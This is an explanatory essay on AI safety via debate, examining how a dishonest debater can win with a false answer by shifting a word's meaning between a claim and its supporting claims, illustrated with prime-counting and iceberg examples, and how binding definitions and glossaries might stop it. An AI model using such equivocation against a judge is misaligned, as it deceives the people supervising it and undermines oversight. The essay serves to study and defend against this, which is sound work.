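# Binding definitions in AI debate trees

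## How can a word change its meaning inside a debate tree?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two systems answer a question and argue for their answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who could not have settled the question alone. Training rewards the system that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Research on it continues. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, turns the gaps in the method into a research agenda.

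A debater can win with a false answer by using a word in one sense in the main claim and in another in the claims that support it. An obvious remedy is to make debaters define their terms before they argue, but to judge whether that would work, we need to know the rules of the debate and exactly how the cheat works under them.

In the simplest version, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The method depends on a hope that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

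Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. The full reason for the right answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate can be short because it follows a single path through the tree.

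A debate tree consists of a claim, the smaller claims a debater offers to support it, and whatever supports those in turn. Each claim is the parent of the child claims directly beneath it. When the debaters disagree about a parent, they argue about one disputed child, then one of its children, until they reach a claim narrow enough for the judge to check. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the logic in an interview with Daniel Filan. One debater has a tree in its head, and the other searches it for a faulty leaf. If a capable searcher ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the tree despite having seen almost none of it.

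That inference holds only if the opponent is competent and, as is easy to overlook, words keep the same meaning from parent claim to child claim. A true child claim does not support its parent if the two only appear to be about the same thing.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and equivocation

Words can be unclear in more than one way. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, the animal and the club. "Bald" is vague because it has no sharp border, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, also treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty in interpretation, though people often discuss them together. A word can also just lack detail, which is usually harmless. Someone who says "I am going to visit my aunt" doesn't specify which side of the family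 she belongs to, but "aunt" has the same meaning either way.

One question, such as "which kind of bat?", will often clear up an ambiguity, but vagueness is harder to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. Even a calculation that counts any value above 30 as obese leaves borderline cases, and a weight-for-height chart doesn't settle all of them either, because it ignores the ratio of fat to muscle. Putting a number in a definition moves the border to a more convenient place and narrows it, but doesn't always eliminate it.

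The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines equivocation as a bad argument that uses an ambiguous expression at least twice, with one meaning the first time and another the second. A standard example is "The end of life is death. The end of life is happiness. So death is happiness." "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. Each premise is acceptable on its own reading, but the repeated wording hides the change in meaning.

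In the textbook case the two occurrences are a line apart, but in a debate tree they can be in different claims, several rounds apart. A meaning shift is any change in what an expression means between a parent claim and its children, deliberate or not, and honest people often make such shifts. A reader who commented on the OpenAI work discussed below described a correct argument in which x stands for 4 in one place and 2 in another, because somebody has squared it in between. The reader thought the context would make clear what x referred to, which seems right for an argument on a single page.

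### One claim, two readings

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate using people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about tricky physics puzzles before judges who knew less physics than they did. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that in free-form debates the dishonest side often got away with dodging questions. To stop this, the team made the debaters focus on one disputed child claim at a time. The dishonest debater then claimed to have meant whatever suited the part of the argument under attack.

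The pattern is simple enough to write down. A debater wants to establish Y, which is false, and offers two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X can reasonably be read as X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks step 1, the debater says that X meant X1 all along, and X1 is true. If the opponent attacks step 2, the debater says that X meant X2, and X2 does imply Y.

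Each defence is correct on its own, which makes the exploit a particular problem for debate. "X1 is true" would survive any amount of checking, and so would "X2 implies Y". The one false claim is X2 itself, which the debater never has to defend. A judge who settles the debate by closely checking the step the opponent picked will find that step sound, and the false answer wins. Barnes's argument from a sound leaf to a sound tree then fails, even though the leaf contains no false statement.

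A debater can shift the meaning of a vague word in the same way. Suppose one argues that a boy needs treatment because he is obese. If the opponent doubts that the boy is obese, the debater can set a low threshold for obesity. If the opponent doubts that obesity calls for treatment, the debater can raise the threshold. "Obese" can be made precise in many ways (philosophers call them precisifications), and two of these can serve as X1 and X2 even though they are not separate dictionary senses.

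Barnes and colleagues liken the exploit to the "motte and bailey" fallacy, a name that comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) describes a medieval castle with a pleasant stretch of land, the bailey, that is hard to defend, and a dank stone tower, the motte, that is easy to defend but that nobody wants to live in. Similarly, a speaker takes an attractive but weak position, retreats to a dull but safe one when challenged, and returns to the first once the challenge has passed.

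The X1/X2 exploit resembles a motte-and-bailey doctrine, but less closely than the popular use of the phrase suggests. In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel insisted that such a doctrine is strictly neither a fallacy nor, in general, equivocation, because its defender can retreat from one set of statements to a different one without any word changing its meaning. The exploit is closer to what he calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem credible because it can also be read as a trivial truth. His example is "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like a radical thesis about right and wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" meant only people's beliefs about right and wrong.

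Shackel's account also gives a reason to doubt that definitions will put an end to this. One of his ways of building a motte is arbitrary redefinition, which he names after Humpty Dumpty. He accuses Michel Foucault of defining "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements and then drawing conclusions that sound exciting only if "truth" has its ordinary meaning. In that case, the definition is itself the motte the speaker retreats to.

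### Two primes between 5 and 10

Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine.

To support the count of nine, the dishonest debater splits the range in half and claims five primes up to 10. That leaves four for the upper half, which is correct, so only the count for the lower half is false. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the debate moves to that disagreement.

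"There are five primes up to 10" is now the parent claim, and the dishonest debater splits it again, claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10", which add up to five. The first child claim is true, since the primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5. Whether the second is true depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in the range | "There are two" | Do the two child claims give five? |
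|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | True | No: 5 is in both counts, so there are only four different primes |
| No | 7 | False | Yes: the ranges do not overlap, so the counts would add up to five |

The top row is X1, which is true but doesn't support the parent claim, and the bottom row is X2, which is false but is what the parent claim requires. If the honest debater says that the range holds only one prime, the dishonest one can point to 5 and 7. If the honest debater says that the sum counts 5 twice, the dishonest one can reply that the second range obviously starts after 5.

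In the writeup, the honest debater resolves this ambiguity through cross-examination, which means questioning a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=", and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under this definition, the second child claim is false, and the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead of the child claim.

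Irving and colleagues had used prime counting two years earlier, in a version that makes the trick impossible. They split the range into [0, x/2) and [x/2, x), where a square bracket includes the boundary number and a round one excludes it, so the number in the middle belongs only to the upper half. For x = 10, the lower half contains the primes 2 and 3 and the upper half contains 5 and 7, for a total of four. A debater who wants five has to state a plainly wrong count for one of the halves. The brackets define "between", and both sides accept that definition before the debate starts. Such a definition is easy to write in arithmetic, but the physics debaters had to rely on phrases such as "the displacement due to the iceberg", which have no standard notation.

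### Why a tree is worse than a page

An attentive reader with the whole prime argument on one page would probably notice that it counts 5 twice. The judge of a debate tree is less likely to notice, because under the OpenAI rules the judge decides on the final round, where one side says there are two primes between 5 and 10 and the other says there is one. Taken alone, that looks like a minor disagreement about whether "between" includes 5, and many sensible people would side with the debater who includes it. The inclusive reading is illegitimate because the neighbouring claim about the primes up to 5 has already counted 5, but the final round is not about that claim.

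The rules let the judge read earlier rounds for context, but those rounds contained little text. A debater had 250 characters for a claim and the two to four smaller claims supporting it, and the team wanted judges to finish within ten minutes. Barnes and colleagues see a general difficulty. Debate is useful for big questions because it breaks them into pieces small enough to check, but separating a piece from the surrounding text removes the context that settled what its words meant. The harmless shift in x is clear when the whole argument is on one page, but may not be when the argument is split up.

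For this reason the judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously. In so little space the honest debater will say ambiguous things too.

A change of meaning is even harder to catch when the judge does not know the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge with no training in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, who must decide whether a certain object is unique. The judge can still check the form of the inference, which is that if two things are unique, then so is a third. This check relies entirely on each word keeping the same meaning throughout, and the judge would have no way of noticing if one did not. Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past such a judge. They also worry about a debate of 100 statements in which a person can take in only three at a time. That person would never notice a meaning that drifts a little every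 few statements.

Barnes and colleagues concede that two readings alone are not much of a threat, since the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant. The danger comes when nobody can spell out X in the space available, so that at least two readings remain after every clarification. Their example is a long computation. A dishonest debater gives a wrong final result and describes the state of the machine at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the judge could read each state in full, the honest debater would only have to point to the half that contains the error. But the states are too big, so the judge gets summaries. These do little harm at the first split, because the only middle state that follows from the start must differ in at least one digit from the only one that leads to the claimed end, and the honest debater can ask about that digit.

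After two moves, all three descriptions are summaries. There may be a vast number of middle states that fit some reading of the first summary and a vast number that fit some reading of the last, but none that fits both. In that case, no manageable number of questions will show which half is wrong. Each step down the tree would have halved the range where the error could be if the states were exact, but with summaries it can give the dishonest debater new room for interpretation.

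In a small experiment in Irving and colleagues' paper, a liar did better when it could change its lie. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a weak classifier that acted as judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. When any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, so that the lie could differ from one branch of the game to another, the honest side won 74.4%. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. The liar here committed to an answer, which was easy to pin down because it was one of ten digits whose meanings nobody disputes. A debater who has to commit to a reading of "between" or "obese" must do it in other words, which can also be ambiguous or vague.

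## What would make a definition binding?

A definition is binding if the debater who gave it cannot change it later without a penalty or an open amendment. Without such a rule, a debater can say in the first round that "displacement" means one thing and rely on another meaning in the fourth, and a judge who bases the decision on the last round may never compare the two. Enforcing the rule requires a record of what each term means, a way to compare later claims with that record, and a penalty for departing from it without an open amendment. No published experiment appears to have tested such a rule in AI debate, so a specification has to draw on existing debate rules and logic.

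### What the 2020 rules fix

The OpenAI rules already included something like a glossary. A debater could put text in curly brackets, give it a number such as (3), and then write "(3)" instead of the text. Barnes and colleagues added this to save space. It also prevented debaters from misquoting earlier claims, since the judge could trust that each number referred to the original text. But it doesn't settle what the words mean. Two debaters can agree that (3) stands for "the iceberg's displacement increases" and still disagree about whether "the iceberg" includes the air trapped inside it.

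Cross-examination can also establish the sense of a term, because the saved copy can define it on request in at most 200 characters. A debater caught in a contradiction risks losing the whole debate. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater loses if judges have compelling evidence that it misled them.

These rules do not include a running list of each debater's commitments. Kovařík and Carey argue in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) that such commitments seem critical for debate to work. They imagine two debaters arguing about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debate continues until someone contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes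 a claim specific enough for the judge to check.

To make definitions binding, a debate needs "effect rules", which specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. Kovařík and Carey leave these rules to future work. Their mathematical model doesn't need them because its debaters only reveal the values of numbered features, so there are no words to reinterpret. For a debate in words, the effect rule would be that once a debater has entered a definition, every later use of the term commits that debater to the defining text.

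### Three forms of definition

A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning for the debate. It involves no commitment that this meaning agrees with earlier use (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Definitions*, 2008). If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then "raimexes are rational" is certain, although nobody has learned anything about the world. In the iceberg debate, a debater might stipulate that "displacement" means the volume below the waterline.

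Debaters will usually narrow an existing word rather than invent one like "raimex". This is called precisification, which means replacing a vague or ambiguous claim with one of its more exact readings. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* gives the example of "youth", which has no precise upper age. A philosopher comparing the moral responsibilities of youths and adults might define a youth as a developmentally average person under a certain age. The narrower claim is easier to argue about, but settling it settles the original question only if the cut-off is reasonable for that question. The claim that it is reasonable is a bridge claim, which someone has to defend.

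An operational definition gives a test. For example, "the water spills over" could mean that a tray placed dry under the tub is wet ten minutes after the air escapes from the iceberg. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists stipulative, precising and operational definitions as separate kinds, but one definition can be of several kinds. The tray test is also a stipulation, since nobody ordinarily means exactly that by "spills over".

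A glossary node can hold a definition of either sort. It is an entry in the argument graph with a link to every claim that uses the term, much as safety engineers attach definitions to the structured arguments they call safety cases. An entry for "iceberg" might read "the ice together with any air sealed inside it". A judge who sees only the last claim can follow the link to the definition, but would miss one given in a debater's opening statement.

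None of this yet says when the definition takes effect or what happens to someone who ignores it. One workable set of choices is:

| | Stipulative definition | Operational definition | Glossary node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Displacement" means the volume below the waterline | The water spills over if a dry tray under the tub is wet after ten minutes | Entry: "iceberg" means the ice and any air sealed inside it |
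| When it becomes final | At the end of the turn in which its author first uses the term | Before anyone knows the result of the test | When both debaters have seen the entry, which then gets a version number |
| Which claims inherit it | Its author's later claims in that part of the tree | Claims about cases in which somebody can run the test | Every claim with a link to the entry, whoever made it |
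| How to amend it | Announce the change and reargue the claims that relied on the old meaning | Give the new test a new name and keep the old result | Issue a new version and recheck every linked claim |
| Who detects a breach | The opponent, through cross-examination | Anyone who repeats the test | A program for missing links, and a person or model for uses that do not fit |
| What a breach costs | The claim that relied on the shift, or the whole debate if it was deliberate | The claim that the test contradicts | The claim's support for its parent, until the debater repairs it |

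Who writes the entries is a separate choice, and all three forms would work with a debater, a judge or an outsider as author.

### Timing, amendments and breaches

Competitive debating offers a model for when definitions should be fixed. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes a rule in American policy debate that bars new arguments in the last four speeches, which stops a team from saving its best point until nobody can answer it. A commenter who works on AI debate proposes a looser version, in which an argument must appear in the first speech or respond directly to a new development. Both rules concern arguments, but the looser one would suit definitions better because no debater can foresee every word that will matter. Operational definitions are an exception and need the stricter rule, because a debater who has already looked at the tray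 can choose between two minutes and ten to get the answer they want.

Honest debaters will need to amend their definitions too, since first definitions are often clumsy. Barnes and colleagues had a procedure for human debaters that could work here. If a debater gave an answer in cross-examination that the opponent had not expected, the two went back to the relevant round, the debater confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there so the opponent could make different moves. An amended definition could similarly reopen the debate at the first claim that relied on the old one.

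A debater could keep amending definitions so that the debate never ends. The OpenAI team relied on good faith to prevent endless backtracking, which doesn't help with a system trained to win. The commenter on the 2026 post mentions another option, where a debater who wants an extra round gives up some of their own reward. Amendments could carry the same penalty, though its size would need tuning. If it is too small, a debater can gradually change a term's meaning through repeated amendments, and if it is too large, an honest debater will keep defending a bad definition.

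A heavy penalty for a breach creates a similar problem, because it makes accusations valuable. Barnes and colleagues sketched, but had not tested, a game in which each side is a team of two and one member of each team leaves the room. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has explained an old claim to suit his present needs. Bob's absent partner reads the debate only as far as that claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

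A reader of the writeup objected that a blind guess is right half the time. A team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should therefore make an accusation whether or not it has noticed anything, even if a wrong guess means losing. Another worry in the comments was that the accuser could ask a question so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently.

Written definitions should make both tricks harder. The accuser has to point to an entry and to a claim that departs from it, and the judge can reject the accusation if the claim matches the entry. Somebody still has to decide whether a use fits the entry, and that can be a close call. So it seems better for a debater who commits an ordinary breach to lose only the claim that depended on the shift, and to lose the whole debate only in clear cases of deception. Treating every accidental slip as a lie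 would also punish the honest side.

### Checking one link

Once the definitions are on record, checking a single step in the tree is fairly mechanical. Barnes and colleagues' iceberg argument can show how. An iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a tub of water, and the dishonest debater makes the parent claim that when the air escapes, the water spills over. There are two child claims:

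- When the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases.
- If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

The check then goes like this:

1. List the defined terms in the parent and the children, and find the version of each definition that applied when the debater made the claims.
2. Replace each term with its defining text, in the parent and the children alike. If the defining text contains another defined term, replace that too, and continue until none is left.
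3. Put the original wording aside and ask whether the rewritten children, if they were all true, would establish the rewritten parent.
4. Ask whether each rewritten child is in fact true.

Suppose "displacement" means the volume below the waterline, and "iceberg" means the ice together with any air sealed inside it. The first child claim then means that the volume of ice and trapped air below the waterline increases when the air escapes. This is false, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes that weight.

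If "iceberg" means only the ice, the first child claim becomes true, because the ice sinks lower once the air has gone. But the second now means that the water spills over whenever more ice is below the waterline, which is false, because the extra ice only takes up room that the air had occupied. The debater needed one definition for the first child claim and the other for the second. Step 2 puts the same definition into both, so one of them must be false.

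In this example the failure shows up at step 4 because the debater stated the second child claim. If the debater had left it out and moved straight from "displacement increases" to "the water spills over", the failure would show up at step 3. The check works either way, which is useful because people often leave out the weakest step.

A program could do steps 1 and 2. The last two steps need judgement, but the judge no longer has to remember how a debater used a word three rounds ago. In debates without cross-examination, the honest debater had to ask for clarification or explain that mismatch within a small character limit, and Barnes and colleagues found that this did not seem to work reliably.

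A definition can't always replace the word it defines. *On Rigorous Definitions* (Belnap, 1993) takes an example from Plato, in which Euthyphro defines the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates gets him to consider the plausible claim that the gods love holy acts because they are holy. If "what the gods love" replaces the second "holy", the claim becomes that the gods love these acts because the gods love them, which explains nothing. The definition may still pick out exactly the right acts, but it can't replace "holy" after "because" without losing the explanation.

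Claims about what people believe cause similar trouble. A sailor can believe that the iceberg's displacement has increased without having a view about "the volume of ice and trapped air below the waterline". Debates often involve reasons and beliefs, so if replacing a term with its definition produces nonsense, that does not by itself prove that someone changed the term's meaning. Belnap concludes that a definition must come with some indication of the contexts it is meant for. A glossary entry could have a field for this.

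### Two tests for the definition itself

The link check doesn't test the definition itself, which can be defective before anyone uses it. Logicians have two standard tests for definitions, eliminability and conservativeness. Belnap learned most of the theory from Patrick Suppes's *Introduction to Logic* (1957) and, like Suppes, credits it to the Polish logician Leśniewski. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that attribution a mistake, and its *Notes to Definitions* trace eliminability back to Pascal and to Porphyry in the third century.

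Both tests compare the language before and after someone adds the definition. Let T be the background theory, P the earlier definitions and D the new one. In a debate, T could be the claims that both sides accept, which the 2020 rules already let the judge treat as true.

Eliminability requires that for every sentence B containing the new term, there is a sentence B′ without it such that T, P and D together prove B and B′ equivalent, so anyone who dislikes the new term can do without it. "A sibling is a brother or a sister" passes, provided that "brother" and "sister" do not depend on "sibling". If an earlier entry defines a brother as a male sibling, replacing "sibling" brings the word back, and step 2 of the link check never finishes. Each glossary entry should therefore use only ordinary words and terms from earlier entries.

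Belnap's failing example matters for operational definitions. Suppose someone defines "soluble" by saying that if a thing is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That works for a lump of sugar already in a glass. It doesn't settle whether a lump still in the packet is soluble, so we cannot use it to replace "soluble" in "this lump is soluble", even though people want to know about the untested lumps. A definition that relies on the tray under the tub has the same defect if it applies only where there is a tray.

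The obvious repairs don't help much. Adding that things of the same natural kind are all soluble or all insoluble would let one tested lump settle the rest, but that is a substantive claim about nature and doesn't belong in a definition. Another repair is to call a thing soluble if and only if the statement "if it is put in water, it dissolves" is true. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so this definition makes everything that never touches water soluble, even a stone. Belnap notes that this last version passes both tests and is still a bad definition. The tests check whether a definition is well formed, not whether it means what people wanted to ask about.

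A definition passes the conservativeness test if it adds no new claims in the old vocabulary, meaning that any sentence without the new term that follows from T, P and D already followed from T and P. The sibling definition passes because the only new sentences it lets us prove are about siblings. Belnap's failing example is a gang member who introduces the word "noid" by announcing that all the guys across Divider Street are noids and that all noids are born losers. Together these imply that all the guys across Divider Street are born losers, a claim that doesn't contain "noid" and that the gang may never have agreed to. If the gang had already accepted that claim, the same definition would pass, so the result depends on T.

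A debater could do this with the iceberg by defining "displacement" so that it increases whenever more ice goes below the waterline, and so that the water rises whenever it increases. The definition sounds like physics, but it implies that the water rises whenever more ice goes below the waterline, which is the false claim the debater needs. The link check would miss this if it treated the entry as true. Belnap's remedy is to separate the assertion from the definition. "Displacement" can keep its meaning as a volume, and "the water rises whenever displacement increases" becomes a claim in the tree that the opponent can attack.

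The same remedy applies when someone introduces a name on the assumption that the thing named exists. The astronomer Leverrier introduced "Vulcan" as the name of the planet causing certain astronomical anomalies. Relativity later explained the anomalies, and there was no such planet. Belnap would split Leverrier's definition into a claim that exactly one such planet exists and a definition of Vulcan as that planet. A debater who defines a term as "the cause of the accident" should have to defend the claim that there was only one cause.

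Another way to fail is especially close to the problem of shifting meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two definitions of a property G:

- x is G if and only if x > 3 and x < 10
- x is G if and only if x > y and x < 10

The first definition is fine. The second leaves y open, which produces a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, because 5 is a G if y is 3 but not if y is 7. An unclear word in a debate often leaves a similar variable open, such as the point where "between" starts or the threshold for "obese", and a debater can fill it in differently each time. The standard rules forbid a variable in the defining text that does not also appear on the left-hand side. For a glossary, this would mean either stating the threshold or writing "obese by standard y" wherever the term appears, so that any change of standard is visible.

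These tests have exact answers only in a formal language. Belnap says a language that tolerates vagueness needs its own account of definitions, and debaters will mostly use such a language. A judge or model would have to apply the tests as questions and could answer them incorrectly.

The standard rules also require the defined term to be new, but debaters will want to define existing words. A marked label such as "displacement-1" would help. A debater who wanted to apply a common belief about displacement to displacement-1 would then have to state that belief in the tree as a bridge claim.

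### Argument graphs without meanings

In two recent systems that build and score argument graphs, the formal definition of the graph does not include glossary nodes.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has several language models discuss a question and turns the discussion into trees of arguments. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and links mark which arguments attack or support others. The system calculates the main argument's final strength from the scores and links below it. It can also delete one link and recalculate to find out which line of reasoning decided the result. The trees don't record what a term means. "There are two primes between 5 and 10" could get a high score because it is true on one reading, and then add its strength to a parent argument that depends on the other reading.

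A definition would need a separate type of link that passes a term's meaning to the claims that use it without changing their scores. If it were added as an ordinary argument, it would need a score and a plus or minus sign, as though it were evidence for one side. ARGORA's trees also allow each argument only one parent, while a definition has to connect to every claim that uses the term.

ARGORA also filters out arguments whose text is too similar to what is already in the graph. This keeps paraphrases from piling up, but it could also remove a conflicting definition. "The range includes 5" and "the range excludes 5" are nearly the same sentence, so a similarity score might treat the second as a repeat of the first.

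*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of arguments with numerical weights for how strongly each one attacks or defends another. A language model scores the attacks one pair at a time, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a ranking. This raised average agreement between different judge models from 0.34 to 0.62 for separately written arguments and from 0.31 to 0.63 for arguments from multi-turn debates, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Misra and colleagues say the ranking measures how well an argument stands up to the attacks in the graph, not whether it is true.

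They also give a yes-or-no version of this idea, in which an argument is "structurally sufficient" if something in the graph attacks each of its attackers. The X1/X2 exploit meets this standard because the debater has a reply to an attack on either step, even though the two replies contradict each other. To change the result, the opponent has to separately attack the change in X's meaning and keep the debater from answering that attack. A glossary entry for X would give the opponent something to cite in that attack.

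## Does fixing a definition stop the shift or move it elsewhere?

If only one word in an argument shifts, fixing its meaning stops the X1/X2 exploit. The debater claims that X is true and that X implies the false claim Y. The debater may still choose what X means, but must now use that meaning in both steps. At least one step must then be false, because if both were true, Y would be true. The false step is the inference to Y if the debater chose X1, and X itself if the debater chose X2. The opponent can read the definition to see which step to attack.

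The same reasoning applies to a parent claim with any number of children and a word with any number of senses. If the parent is false, no single sense of the word can make all the children true and the inference from them valid. But this assumes that every other word keeps its meaning, and that the parent, as defined, is the claim somebody wanted settled. Most ways of getting around a definition violate one of these assumptions.

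Even in the simple case, the judge still has to find out whether the suspect step is true. *On equivocation* (2003) argues that someone who equivocates makes an epistemological error, not a logical one. That is a fair description of what remains once the debater has settled on X2. The argument is then valid but relies on a premise that nobody has good reason to believe, and debate at least has a method for dealing with such premises.

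### Drawing a distinction after the fact

An opponent may not notice an ambiguity until she has accepted both premises of an argument. In *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998), the philosopher Jan Albert van Laar illustrates this with an example from Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies*. The argument is that whatever the law prescribes is obligatory, and failing to do something obligatory deserves disapproval, so failing to do what the law prescribes deserves disapproval. An opponent who accepts both premises and still doubts the conclusion seems to contradict herself. But "obligatory" can mean legally or morally required, and the first premise is plainly true in the legal sense, while the second is plainly true in the moral sense.

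Jim Mackenzie, who designed formal rules for arguments between two parties, gave this opponent a reply called "Distinguo", Latin for "I distinguish". In van Laar's version, she replaces each earlier commitment with a more exact one. She accepts that what the law prescribes is legally obligatory, and that failing to do what is morally obligatory deserves disapproval. From then on, every statement containing "obligatory" carries an index that shows its sense. The charge of inconsistency fails because the conclusion follows only if both premises have the same index, and whichever index they share, she rejects one of them.

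This works much like a definition, but nobody had to foresee that "obligatory" would cause trouble or say what it means in general. The opponent only had to name two senses and attach one to each commitment. In a debate with binding definitions, the two senses could go into the glossary as "obligatory-1" and "obligatory-2".

The debater who made the argument can still defend it. He can choose the moral sense and try to show that people have a moral duty to do whatever the law prescribes. He can say that he meant "legally or morally obligatory". That makes the premise about the law true, but he must then defend the claim that breaking any legal duty deserves disapproval. He can also say that "disapproval" includes legal as well as moral disapproval. Van Laar thinks a reasonable defence may be possible, and concludes that the argument is not a straightforward fallacy. This is a reason not to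 end a debate as soon as an opponent shows that a word has two senses in the argument, since an honest debater may have worded a good argument carelessly.

Some distinctions between senses of a word don't affect the argument. In Van Laar's example, "duck" can mean any duck or only a female one. Suppose an opponent has accepted that Donald is a duck and that ducks are female. To avoid the conclusion that Donald is female, she says she meant the narrow sense for Donald and the wide sense for ducks in general. This doesn't help her, because anything that is a duck in the narrow sense is also a duck in the wide sense. In general, a shift between senses is harmless if the sense the debater has proved implies the sense the debater uses next. A judge who finds a change of meaning should check for this before rejecting the argument.

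### Words that nobody defines

Fixing a definition can move the shift into the words of the definition. Van Laar's *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective* discusses a Dutch court case about W.B., who had been drinking and whose driving licence a judge had suspended. Police arrested him as he walked along pushing his car towards a car park with the engine running. He was not driving in the strict sense, but he was in a wider one. If everyone had agreed beforehand that driving means "controlling a moving car", W.B. could still have said that a man on foot doesn't control a car, and the prosecution could have said that nobody else was controlling it. The ambiguity would have moved from "driving" to "controlling". The parties could define "controlling" as well, but the chain of definitions has to end in undefined words.

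It is also hard to know which words to define. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* argues that words like "bank", which textbooks often use to illustrate equivocation, rarely mislead anyone. It would sound odd to say that a biologist is working on a bank and so is a financier if one is at a riverside and the other at a financial institution. But we can naturally say that stopping at a red light is obligatory and so is helping someone in need, because "obligatory" has a general sense that covers both legal and moral obligation. The legal and moral senses are similar enough for a listener to mix them up.

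If that is right, debaters who list ambiguous words at the start will tend to list the wrong ones. They will include "bank", which would have confused nobody, and overlook words that seem to need no definition, such as "obligatory", or "between" in the prime-number debate.

According to Van Laar, another reason even honest speakers can't avoid ambiguity is that they have to guess which senses the listener will distinguish, and they can guess wrong. W.B. may have thought that "drive" had only one sense. Van Laar therefore doesn't exclude ambiguous sentences from a discussion altogether. He compares the rules of discussion to those of football. Using an ambiguous sentence before anyone has complained about it is like a bad tackle, which is a foul within the game, but using it again while the complaint stands is like bringing on a second ball, after which the player is no longer playing football.

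His procedure for complaints works roughly like this:

1. The critic names the sentence and lists the things it could mean, in words that she considers clear.
2. The debater either accepts the complaint or tests her list against the shared language. If two of the readings mean the same thing, or the sentence cannot have one of them, she must withdraw the complaint.
3. If the complaint stands, the debater restates his whole argument so far. He replaces every occurrence of the sentence with one of her readings or with a reading of his own.
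4. The critic may complain that his new readings are ambiguous, but may not say this about the readings she wrote herself.

In step 3 the debater may give the same term different meanings in different places, whereas the link check described earlier applies one definition throughout. The exploit still fails, because the restated argument shows that the debater has claimed that X1 is true and that X2 implies Y, and the critic can attack the missing step from X1 to X2. Step 4 limits the regress of definitions, since the critic can't keep demanding explanations of words she supplied.

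A critic can also make the stronger accusation of equivocation, but she must then claim that she will win whichever reading the debater chooses. If he picks a reading and wins with it, she must withdraw the accusation. This improves on the OpenAI team's untested guessing game, where a blind accusation had an even chance of success, because here the accuser has to beat the clarified argument.

The weak point is the test in step 2. Van Laar imagines a machine that checks whether a sentence can have a given reading in a given context. No such machine exists, so in an AI debate a judge or another model would have to make that check. He also accepts that the language sometimes gives no clear answer, as with "drive". In those cases the critic's list stands, because the debater is trying to persuade her. That seems fair between two people who want to settle a disagreement, but a critic trained to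 win could abuse the rule by inventing more and more readings. Van Laar's *Ambiguity in argument* provides ways to examine whether a complaint was appropriate, partly to discourage nitpicking and excessive precision.

### A definition that makes the claim true

A debater can also choose a definition on which the disputed claim must be true. Within an argument, this often just moves the burden of proof to another premise. Van Laar considers an extreme legal positivist who stipulates that "obligatory" means both legally and morally obligatory, because he believes the two are the same. The premise about disapproval is now safe, but he has to defend the premise that whatever the law prescribes is obligatory in both senses.

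Fixing a definition has a different effect when the defined word is in the conclusion. If the debater stipulates that an act "deserves disapproval" when the law penalizes it, he can defend the conclusion that breaking the law deserves disapproval by citing the penalties. He still has not shown that breaking the law is wrong, which is presumably what the other side doubted.

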